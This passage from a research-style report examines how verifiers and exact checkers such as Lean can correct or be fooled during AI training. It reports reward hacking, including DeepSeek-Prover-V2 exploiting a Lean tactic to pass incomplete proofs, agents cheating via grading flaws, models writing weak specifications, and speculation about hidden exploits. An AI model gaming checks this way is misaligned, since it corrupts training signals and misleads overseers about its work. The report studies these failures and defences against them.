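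The second failure was in the law itself, which the researchers tested on short programs built from ten arithmetic operations. Running such a program gives its true score. A simple verifier had a correlation of about 0.50 with the true score, but with 4,096 candidates it achieved only 0.32 of what a perfect verifier would, less than the law predicted. Language models judging real code did better than the law predicted, reaching 0.74 with 32 candidates despite a correlation of about 0.12.

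The mismatch is partly because selection depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that gives most programs nearly the same score can have a low correlation and still rank the best program first. A version of the law based on ranks predicted the judges' results on individual problems with a median error of 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the original. It didn't significantly improve predictions for the artificial programs.

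The third failed prediction was that the true score of a weak verifier's choices would fall as N grew. It had fallen in the first, smaller experiment, but in the larger one it levelled off at about 0.19. A stronger verifier's choices kept improving up to the largest N. Under the law, the true score cannot fall, because ρ√(2 ln N) only rises as N grows. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires errors that aren't normally distributed, such as a flaw that only the highest-scoring outputs share.

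The main result about correction also held in the larger experiment. After refitting on exact results, the verifier overrated the programs found by three kinds of search by at most 0.04, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 without refitting. One kind was designed to move to programs unlike any that had been checked. However, the verifier did not underrate its attackers' programs, which it had done in the smaller experiment.

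### Refitting a reward model during training

Selection leaves the model that writes the candidates unchanged. To test correction during reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write short Python programs. The reward model was deliberately simple, a linear formula based on features of the code's text and structure. They fitted it to 1,600 programs whose tests they had run, then compared four versions of training over 400 steps:

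- The reward model stays frozen.
- Every 25 steps, they refit it using test results for 10% of the programs written since the last refit.
- They refit it equally often on equally many programs, but with a language model's estimates as labels.
- Every program's reward comes from running its tests.

| Reward | Reward at the end | True score at the end | Highest true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
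| Refitted on a judge's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen model, the true score fell 90% from its peak while the reward rose. The programs shrank to about 17 tokens and mostly did not work. When the model was refitted on test results, the final true score was six times as high as with the frozen model. The refitted version reached 86% of the score obtained by testing every program, using about a tenth of the test runs.

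Refitting the reward model on the judge's estimates also helped, so part of the benefit comes from updating the model at all. But those estimates differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, and the final score was 0.109 lower than when the model was refitted on the test results.

Even when every reward came from real tests, the true score fell by a third from its peak. An exact reward cannot be hacked in the same way here, so some of the decline in all four runs probably has another cause, such as unstable training or harder problems late in the run. The experiment was also small, with one model, one reward model and one run per version, all on a single consumer computer.

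The same test results did not work as a warning sign of reward hacking. The researchers expected the reward model's error on the checked programs to rise and fall with the amount of reward hacking, but the rank correlation over 15 refits was only 0.06. Low error on a few checked outputs would therefore not have been a safe reason to stop checking.

### Which outputs to check

Refitting used programs that the model had just written. In the experiments with artificial programs, the researchers compared a similar choice, checking the verifier's own top picks, with checking random programs. They measured the true score of the verifier's pick as a share of the best available score, averaged over different numbers of candidates. The share was 0.617 with 150 labels on top picks and 0.595 with 1,500 labels on random programs. In the larger replication, 300 labels on top picks again beat 3,000 on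 random programs.

Labels on current outputs are more useful than labels on random samples because they fall where the verifier's mistakes affect the result. Suppose a verifier overrates a pattern that occurs in one random program in 1,000. A random sample of 1,500 programs will contain one or two examples. But most of the programs the verifier scores highest in a large pool may have the pattern, so labelling 150 of those can expose the mistake many times. Each refit changes which programs score highest, so new labels then expose a different mistake.

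Choosing programs that the verifier was unsure about did not have this effect. With 3,000 labels, that method reached 0.587, compared with 0.579 for random labels and 0.664 for top picks. A verifier can be confident about the programs it overrates most, so selecting uncertain programs can miss them.

The tenfold advantage disappeared on real Python code, where 240 labels on top picks gave a share of 0.144 and 720 random labels gave 0.170, a difference within the margin of error. Each artificial task had its own verifier, but a single verifier had to score Python programs for many problems. The researchers ruled out two explanations: that the verifier was too weak to make informative picks, and that the picks covered too few kinds of program. They suspect that correcting the verifier on its top picks distorts its ranking of the other programs, but they haven't tested this.

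### How a verifier should use the labels

A developer also has to decide how to use exact results to correct the verifier. The researchers tried several methods on a verifier that was a language model judging Python code without running it. The figures show the average difference between the verifier's score and the true score.

| Use of the test results | Error on the verifier's own picks | Error on programs written to fool it |
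|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.326 |
| List of past mistakes in the judge's prompt | 0.397 | 0.457 |
| New model using the judge's score and features of the code | 0.146 | 0.254 |

Showing the judge its mistakes made it less accurate. Training a small model to correct the judge's scores helped, because the small model could learn which kinds of code the judge misjudged.

A simpler correction only rescales the scores. If programs with a score of 0.6 turn out to deserve 0.8 on average, the correction changes every 0.6 to 0.8. This reduced the average error on new problems by about 30%, but it can't improve selection, since the highest score remains the highest. Because the judge usually scored programs too low, the correction raised scores, including those of bad programs that the judge had already overrated. For the most overrated program on each problem, the average excess rose from 0.52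 to 0.76. The average error can therefore fall while errors grow on the outputs that training is most likely to exploit.

### How many exact labels are enough

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report the smallest successful share of exact checks in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using its own judgement of whether each answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on known answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the solutions had filled with empty assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging the judgements of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

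Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had 10% of the true answers and fell only slightly when it had 1%. So few may have been enough partly because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer is correct. An empty assurance that raises this probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. A wrong answer that the judge can recognise, and gives a probability of 0.001, receives a reward of about −6.9, so rare large penalties can cancel frequent small gains.

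In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on majority-vote answers, some of which they replaced with true ones. Training still collapsed when they chose the problems for this at random. It went much better when they chose the problems on which the true answer would change the group-relative advantages most.

They measure this change as the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the vote and the other from the true answer. If the vote is right, the distance is 0 and a label adds nothing. Suppose four of eight solutions give a wrong answer A, three give the right answer B and one gives another wrong answer. The true label reverses the signal for A and B, and the distance is about 5.3. If none of the eight solutions is right, the label only removes a false signal, and the distance is about 2.8. The best problems to label are therefore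 those on which the model sometimes finds the right answer but a wrong answer gets more votes.

Computing this distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate it beforehand. One predicts whether the vote is right, and the other predicts how much a label would change the training signal. The system trains on votes that look reliable, requests true answers for the most valuable doubtful cases and discards the rest. With true answers for 20% of the problems, the system came much closer to the results of fully labeled training than majority voting did.

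The two experiments probably need different amounts of checking because their errors spread differently. An empty assurance can fool the verifier on any problem, so penalizing it on a few problems discourages it on all of them. Correcting a popular wrong answer does little for other problems, because that answer applies to only one. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect can't assume that checking 1% is enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that wider audits left fewer accepted errors.

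An extra penalty for caught errors also affects how many checks are necessary. Li and colleagues first audited the groups with the fewest accepted responses. On arithmetic puzzles, they came within about two percentage points of a full audit's accuracy while using 28% of its labels. Without the extra penalty, choosing those groups worked no better than choosing groups at random.

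## Can the exact checker itself be fooled?

An exact checker can correct a learned verifier only if its own verdicts are right. Lean's verdicts depend on the logic, the kernel and the surrounding software. The logic is the set of rules that define a valid proof. These rules must not allow a proof of False, the proposition that never holds, because every other statement follows from it. The kernel is a program that applies the rules, and it can have bugs. The surrounding software runs the model's file, sends the proof to the kernel, checks that the proof is of the right theorem and turns the result into a reward.

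An error in the surrounding software can make an invalid proof look valid even if the kernel works perfectly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it, caused by a bug in a low-level function that cuts up text. Trail of Bits found the bug while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which AI agents exploited a flaw in the grading program around Lean and learned the method from one another.

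### The flaw that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to use

The AI company DeepSeek ran into a flaw of this kind in 2025, when it trained the theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on rewards from Lean. People can mark a gap in a Lean proof with a placeholder called `sorry`. Lean normally warns about such gaps, and training systems give no reward for a proof that contains one. But under certain conditions, a tactic that searches for useful lemmas could leave a gap without the warning. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model began using this tactic in incomplete proofs that Lean appeared to accept.

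*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) explains that the standard tool for rechecking Lean proofs would not have solved the problem. The tool sent the stored proofs through the kernel again but did not check that the theorem was among them. If the theorem was missing, the kernel never checked it and so reported no errors.

Rute was also concerned that the model needed only an ordinary tactic. Lean users had believed that hiding a theorem from the kernel required a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can change how the file is processed. A reviewer can look for suspicious metaprograms, but ordinary tactics appear in almost every proof.

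### Why training repeats a flaw

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to trigger a flaw in the checker. A mathematician who checks 50 proofs has a 0.5% chance of seeing the flaw, and would probably report it if they did. A training run with a million attempts will trigger it about 100 times, and each time the model gets the same reward as for a valid proof. When no other attempt in the group passes, the invalid proof also gets the largest possible advantage. If training doubled the model's use of the flaw every round, the flaw would appear in about one attempt in ten after ten rounds.

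A flaw that lets a model prove False is also far more useful to it than any real mathematical idea, because the proof works on every problem, including those with false statements, while a good lemma helps with a few related theorems. Such a flaw is also easier to learn to exploit than an unreliable one, because a bug in an exact checker gives the same result whenever the same conditions occur.

Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent Lean kernel nanoda, asked in the discussion Rute started whether the flaw had made DeepSeek's model worse or only inflated its reported results. Another participant replied that the model was worse, because it sometimes gave users invalid proofs and had probably learned to do so in similar situations. With correct feedback, it might have learned to complete those proofs instead.

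### An audit of accepted proofs

Models can keep the habit after the training that produced it ends. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) tested three trained provers without training them further. It compared repeated attempts at a whole proof with a search that proposes intermediate steps and uses Lean's results to decide which to pursue. At first, the study counted a proof as successful if it compiled and contained no visible `sorry`.

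Bodla and Yang then had Lean list the axioms used in every successful proof. A hidden gap appears in this list as a special axiom, even if the source code doesn't contain the word `sorry`. The table shows how many of 659 Putnam problems DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve, and how many of those solutions passed the audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Before audit | After audit | Removed |
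|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one was a real gain. In every row, the audit removed more solutions than GAR's training added for the same prover on a similar collection of problems.

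Each count comes from a single run. Bodla and Yang suggest that the number of invalid proofs rose because the search gives a model with this tendency more opportunities to produce them, and they do not blame the search itself. The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, produced no such proofs on any of the four benchmarks. DeepSeek's model produced none that passed outside the Putnam problems. On one set of 200 physics problems, it attempted something like the known method only once, and that proof did not compile.

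Bodla and Yang describe this as kernel-level auditing, but they relied on Lean's own report of the axioms a proof uses and did not run a second kernel. Their method reveals hidden gaps but would miss a bug that made the kernel accept an invalid step, because a proof containing that step need not use any unusual axiom.

### A checker for hostile proofs

Rute proposed that Lean's developers support an official tool for proofs from untrusted sources. The tool would send the finished proof to a trusted kernel, report the axioms used and compare the theorem with a trusted version. The comparison matters because a file can change the meaning of a theorem without changing its text. In Rute's example, a file redefines "+" as multiplication, and Lean then accepts 1 + 0 = 0.

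The Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, opened the repository for Lean's *Comparator* (2025) a month later. Its documentation says that the FRO built the tool for a series of AI mathematics competitions, but it covers all three of Rute's requests. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the user first writes a trusted file with the theorem and no proof. Comparator then works in four stages:

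1. It builds the submitted file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code in the file can change, and exports the result as data.
2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, match the trusted file.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported proof to the kernel.

The export is necessary because a Lean file is also a program. Opening the file can run code that alters Lean itself, which makes any later verdict from that copy of Lean unreliable. The exported data cannot run code. The sandbox also has to work, and Comparator's documentation includes a workaround for a known weakness in it.

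This design would have caught DeepSeek's flaw. If the theorem had disappeared, the comparison would have failed, and a hidden gap would have shown up as a forbidden axiom.

Some Lean users doubted that better checking would be enough. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, argued that any checker will occasionally contain bugs and that models will keep finding them during training. Rute replied that a small, heavily inspected checker would leave few places for bugs, so exploiting it would take as much ingenuity as finding an error in the kernel itself.

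### The kernel bugs of July 2026

A year later, people working with AI models found such errors. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, a malicious metaprogram could use this error to make the kernel accept a proof of False. The kernel did not check that a certain kind of definition was self-contained, and the fix added this check. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. Comparator was not vulnerable, because it checks the exported proof separately.

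Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Under the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the error in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The error involved inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, every natural number is either zero or one more than another natural number. Some definitions refer to themselves inside another type, and the kernel processes these by building a helper type. Certain arguments disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked them. If one of those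 arguments was invalid, it could lead to a proof of False.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. An hour later, Lean's developers posted a repair that makes the kernel check the missing arguments too. De Moura describes the error as a mistake in the implementation, not in the theory behind Lean.

Nanoda checked those arguments correctly, but it had an unrelated bug in another check. Kumar's disproof combined the two bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. The fix for nanoda had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

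Comparator did not stop this attack (Lean release note, 28 July 2026) because the invalid definition was part of the exported proof. Exporting a proof keeps hostile code away from the kernel, but the kernel must still check the exported data correctly.

The developers then searched for related problems. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list 12 corrections and precautions, at least five of which fix soundness errors. Two of those five, including the Collatz bug, could affect Comparator if it used only Lean's own kernel. The notes for a test version later that month describe further restrictions on inductive types.

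The many repairs made within a few weeks have made the current kernel safer, but they also show that the earlier one had more errors than its users knew. Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggested that people were finding these bugs at the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them. Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points to past soundness bugs in Isabelle, a long-established alternative to Lean.

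The Collatz bug, like Hulin's, could be exploited only through metaprograms. A training system that allowed only ordinary tactics would have prevented a model from exploiting either bug, provided the restriction worked, but it would not have stopped DeepSeek's model.

### What more kernels can stop

If two kernels have unrelated bugs, an accidental error is unlikely to get past both. If each kernel wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and the errors are independent, both would accept only one in 100 million. This figure doesn't apply when someone who knows both bugs combines them deliberately, as in the Collatz disproof.

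A second kernel also helps during training, because if both kernels must accept a proof, a model that exploits a bug in only one earns no reward. Training can reinforce the exploit only after the model finds a bug in each kernel and combines them in a single proof. De Moura also concludes that independent kernels still help, because Kumar's disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep every kernel up to date.

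Kernels written in different languages can share mistakes. Lean4lean, which is written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too because its developers had copied the design for inductive types from the official kernel. Tests can expose some shared errors. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of kernels, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that an experimental version of nanoda accepted 100 of 102 valid tests and rejected all 49 invalid ones. It could still have errors that those 49 tests don't cover.

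A verified kernel comes with a proof that it follows a written specification of the logic. *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives the possibility of such a proof as a reason to write a kernel in Lean, where programmers can also prove theorems about their programs. By September 2026, the unfinished parts of lean4lean's verification still included inductive types, where the Collatz bug had occurred. Lean's manual now lists two other kernels, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), as verified. Both come with Lean, as do lean4lean, nanoda and the official kernel. For untrusted proofs, the manual recommends a Comparator setting that uses several of these kernels.

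| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| List of axioms | Hidden gaps and extra assumptions | Kernel bugs and code that alters Lean |
| Sandbox and export | Code that bypasses or changes the kernel | Flaws in the sandbox and invalid data that the kernel accepts |
| Trusted statement | Missing theorems and changed definitions | A trusted statement that does not mean what its author intended |
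| Several kernels | Bugs in some of the kernels | A shared bug, or a proof that exploits a different bug in each |
| Verified kernel | Departures from the specified rules | Errors in the specification or the systems running the kernel |

Even with all these defences, users must assume that Lean's logic is sound and that Comparator itself works correctly.

### Checking proofs during training

Full checks take time. Bailey argued that rechecking a proof and everything it depends on suits an important mathematical result but not a training loop. Rute proposed computing rewards with a fast checker and running a stricter one periodically and on all final results.

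Periodic checks work best after a flaw has started to spread. Suppose the stricter checker can detect the flaw and is run on 100 randomly chosen accepted proofs. It will miss the flaw 0.6% of the time if 5% of accepted proofs exploit it, but about 90% of the time if only 0.1% do.

GasStationManager suggested a way to catch the checker's mistakes without a better checker. Developers could add false theorems to the training problems, or both a theorem and its negation. If the checker accepts proofs of both, it must have made a mistake, even if nobody knows which is true. This avoids the limit that Moya and colleagues proved for verdicts alone, because developers know in advance that a consistent logic cannot prove both.

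The test might still miss a flaw. Rute pointed out that a model may not try to prove an obviously false theorem, and may exploit a bug only when doing so looks like a legitimate step. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discarded every model that proved a false theorem, they might select models that exploit bugs only on other problems.

Language models could also read the proofs as a second check. GasStationManager gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 one of DeepSeek's invalid proofs, and both identified the gap. But both also rejected a valid proof that relied on a long series of tactics. A model can flag suspicious proofs for developers, but if its judgment determined the reward, training would again depend on a learned verifier.

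### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will get past expert reviewers within a year. The proof must claim a significant result and pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. The yes side wins if the programmers take at least 48 hours to discover that the proof exploits a bug or that its formal statement is subtly wrong.

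A specialist with about eight years of experience in formal methods expects models to exploit bugs in Lean, because Lean is an attractive source of training rewards and reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. It's unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because models were exploiting them. More capable models may hide their exploits better. They might even exploit physical weaknesses in computers with attacks such as Rowhammer, which changes data in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

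The other specialist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts will find the flaw in time. An exploit that fools the kernel usually fails a check in some other part of Lean. For example, if someone writes the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Investigators can load an exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and run this test on every definition automatically. An exploit would have to pass all such tests to go undetected.

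This specialist's main worries include a small exploit buried in an enormous proof, and he admits he has thought less about misleading formal statements. The Collatz disproof supports his view so far, since Claude and the people who reviewed it could tell it was a cheat. But a disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion, and experts might check a proof less closely if they already believed its conclusion.

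Even if a sceptic could expose a flawed proof, that would offer limited reassurance about training. Experts may need only an hour to find the flaw in a proof that someone brings to them, but nobody reads most of the proofs in a training run. A model could be rewarded thousands of times for the same flaw before anyone read a proof that contained it.

### Relying on Lean for the Riemann hypothesis

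The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on these defences more than any earlier proof of comparable importance. Hindustan Times reported that the Lean FRO declared "full confidence" in the proof.

The support for that statement went well beyond one run of the kernel. *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, from the Slovak news agency TASR, reports that dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same proof file. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on the exported proof, so that code in the source files could not interfere. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately built the library's 175,187 modules and examined the axioms. Nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations, which include definitions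 as well as theorems.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that lean4lean accepted every module and that two independent tools matched the five main theorems with their trusted statements. A log by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed checks had found no errors.

Two kernels, one of them out of date, had accepted the invalid Collatz disproof because of bugs that their developers had since fixed. An invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass newer versions of both kernels, the other checkers, and the comparison of its statements. Lean4lean's result adds less evidence than nanoda's for the parts that Lean4lean's developers copied from the official kernel, but the combined evidence is strong.

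This level of scrutiny was possible because there was only one proof and many people wanted to examine it. A training run may produce millions of proofs, and the reward for each usually depends on a much faster check. Mathematicians' confidence in the Riemann proof therefore doesn't extend to every proof that earns a model a reward from Lean.

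## What does a passed check leave unproved?

Even a bug-free checker can't verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. A person or a model has to judge that, which can take more work than the proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project where most of the human effort went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. Reviewers can quickly read a theorem of a few lines, but for a full cryptographic protocol they may have to read a thousand lines of Lean.

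For a program, the formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what the program must do.

### A specification that a useless program satisfies

Suppose a developer wants a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This Lean code meets the specification:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
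    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

Attempts to repair the specification can also fail. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it. The input is the list 2, 1, 1 in every row.

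| Requirement | An output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | The empty list |
| It has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every value in the output occurs in the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| Every value in the input occurs in the output | 1, 2, 2 |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | 1, 1, 2 |

Only the last row forces the program to sort. Even that specification doesn't limit how long the program may take.

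### How training favours weak statements

A model rewarded only when Lean accepts its proof gets nothing for an invalid proof, but if it also writes the specification, it can choose one that is easy to prove. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the sorting task. One attempt proves the full specification, three prove only that the output is in ascending order, and four fail. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each of the four successful attempts has an advantage of +1. Training therefore reinforces each weak specification as strongly as the full one, and the model wrote three times as many weak ones.

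Models have exploited this kind of gap with valid proofs of weaker or easier statements. When Tan trained models to write Dafny programs, part of the rise in reward came from weak specifications. In GAR, some solvers replaced a theorem with an easier one.

Developers can prevent this by setting the statement in advance and rejecting any submission that changes it. The model can then exploit only faults already in the statement.

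### Faulty specifications in CLEVER

Such faults can be common even in specifications that people wrote with care. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems adapted from HumanEval. Each problem has an ordinary-language description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. A model must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

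The researchers ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, through all these tasks. An agent could report that a task was impossible if it gave an argument or a counterexample. The researchers inspected Claude's reports by hand and, mainly from these, concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Between them, the other two agents had also found fault with nearly all of these 80 specifications.

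In 48 of the 80 problems, the author had made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, provided that the list isn't empty. The correct specification is "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number". Replacing "if" with "and" adds the requirement that every list be non-empty. The empty list fails this requirement whatever the program does, so nobody can prove a correct program correct.

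Other faults make a specification too weak, and proof attempts often don't reveal them. The agents proved programs correct against faulty references in 34, 33 and 24 problems, about a third of the programs each agent certified. Those programs may still do what the description asks, but the proofs don't show it. Sosso and colleagues did not train any models, so the audit doesn't show that models learn to seek out such faults. Training against these references would still have rewarded the programs. The faults are also hard to find automatically, since an earlier study that tested the specifications on generated inputs flagged only 18 problems.

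The test of equivalence has a loophole of its own. CLEVER treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

(f meets P on every input) ↔ (f meets Q on every input)

No program meets the faulty specification for the largest number on every input, and the same is true of a specification for the *smallest* number with the same fault. Both sides of the formula are therefore false for every f, so the two specifications count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences during the audit that held only for this reason. Comparing the specifications on each input would solve the problem, because they require different answers for the list 1, 2.

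The test can also reject a good specification. In 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reasonable reading. The readings usually differed on unusual inputs, which short descriptions often leave out. Someone has to decide which reading is intended before a checker can determine whether a program is correct.

### Keeping the original statement and definitions

If reviewers have approved a statement, the checking system must confirm that a model has proved that statement and not a modified one. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, describe how they did this for a set of algebra problems that range from textbook exercises to questions harder than doctoral qualifying exams. Five Lean specialists wrote the statements for the two harder levels, and two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours checking them. For every submitted proof, the system then confirms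 that:

- the Lean kernel accepts the file, including any lemmas the model added
- the file contains no `sorry`
- the text of the theorem and definitions matches the original

Definitions matter as much as the theorem, because 38% of the problems at the hardest level use concepts that Mathlib did not define, such as the Gorenstein ring, a kind of algebraic structure. If a model could change the definition so that no ring satisfied it, any theorem beginning "for every Gorenstein ring" would be trivially true.

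Comparing two statements as text can miss a changed definition, as Rute's redefinition of "+" shows. Comparator avoids this problem by comparing the definitions after Lean has processed them. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for its machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the statement Claude proved matches the one already in Mathlib. The match is strong evidence that Claude proved the intended theorem, because the theorem concerns only whole numbers and their powers, so many people can judge whether Mathlib's version is right.

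### Bugs outside lean-zip's proofs

A specification can be correct and still cover only part of a system. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved properties of it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about its compression method.

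*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude attacked the library. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

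One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the data inside. lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the size against the actual size of the file, so a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data made the program crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. A 64-bit number returns to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴, so when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far larger, and the excess can overwrite other memory. Every proof about the behaviour of a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works, and the kernel does not check that assumption.

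Both bugs were therefore outside what the agents had proved. The article compares this to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

### Tests and proofs about all inputs

The 105.8 million runs are strong evidence that memory errors in lean-zip's verified code are rare, but unlike a proof, they don't cover every input. For this reason, *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* argues for judging AI-written code by proofs.

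Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, applied this idea to existing fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which are small programs that feed generated inputs to software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about compiled code from 123 of these open-source libraries. The team wrote each test's expected outcome as a formal property, Claude wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked it.

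EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not try them all. RBC-Ukraine reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The work also exposed bugs that fuzzing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

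The guarantee depends on a model of the computer that assumes a RISC-V processor, a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. It also covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use. Claude repaired some of the bugs it found, and in those cases the proof applies to the repaired version.

"Does not crash" is also a weak property, since an image decoder that turned every file into a blank picture could satisfy it. But it applies to almost any program, so the team could verify 123 libraries without writing down what each one is supposed to do. Proving that a decoder produces the correct picture would require a formal description of the image format.

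### Tasks with no formal statement

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of checking the work of AI research systems. Formal verifiers come first, followed by software tests and physical experiments. Human judgement, weak signals and model assessments are at the bottom.

Much scientific work falls below the top level because its claims concern the physical world. An experiment can refute such a claim, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose team reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned the method used to identify them.

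Arguments about policy are harder still. Suppose a model argues that a city should lower its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h because this would prevent many deaths at little cost. Different parts of the argument need different kinds of checking:

| Part of the argument | What could check it |
|---|---|
| "Deaths fell from 40 to 30, a drop of 25%" | Exact arithmetic |
| "The city's records show 40 deaths" | A comparison with the records, which may contain errors |
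| "The lower limit caused the drop" | Evidence about what would have happened without it |
| "The benefit is worth the longer journeys" | A judgement about values |

A person could translate the argument into Lean with the last two claims as assumptions. The kernel would then confirm that the conclusion follows from them. It would also confirm an argument against the lower limit that started from the opposite assumptions, so a passed check wouldn't help anyone choose between the two arguments.

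An exact checker could still catch arithmetic errors, which would be useful in training. However, if the reward depended only on the arithmetic, a response with correct sums and a misleading causal claim would get full marks.

### How much assurance can verified software give?

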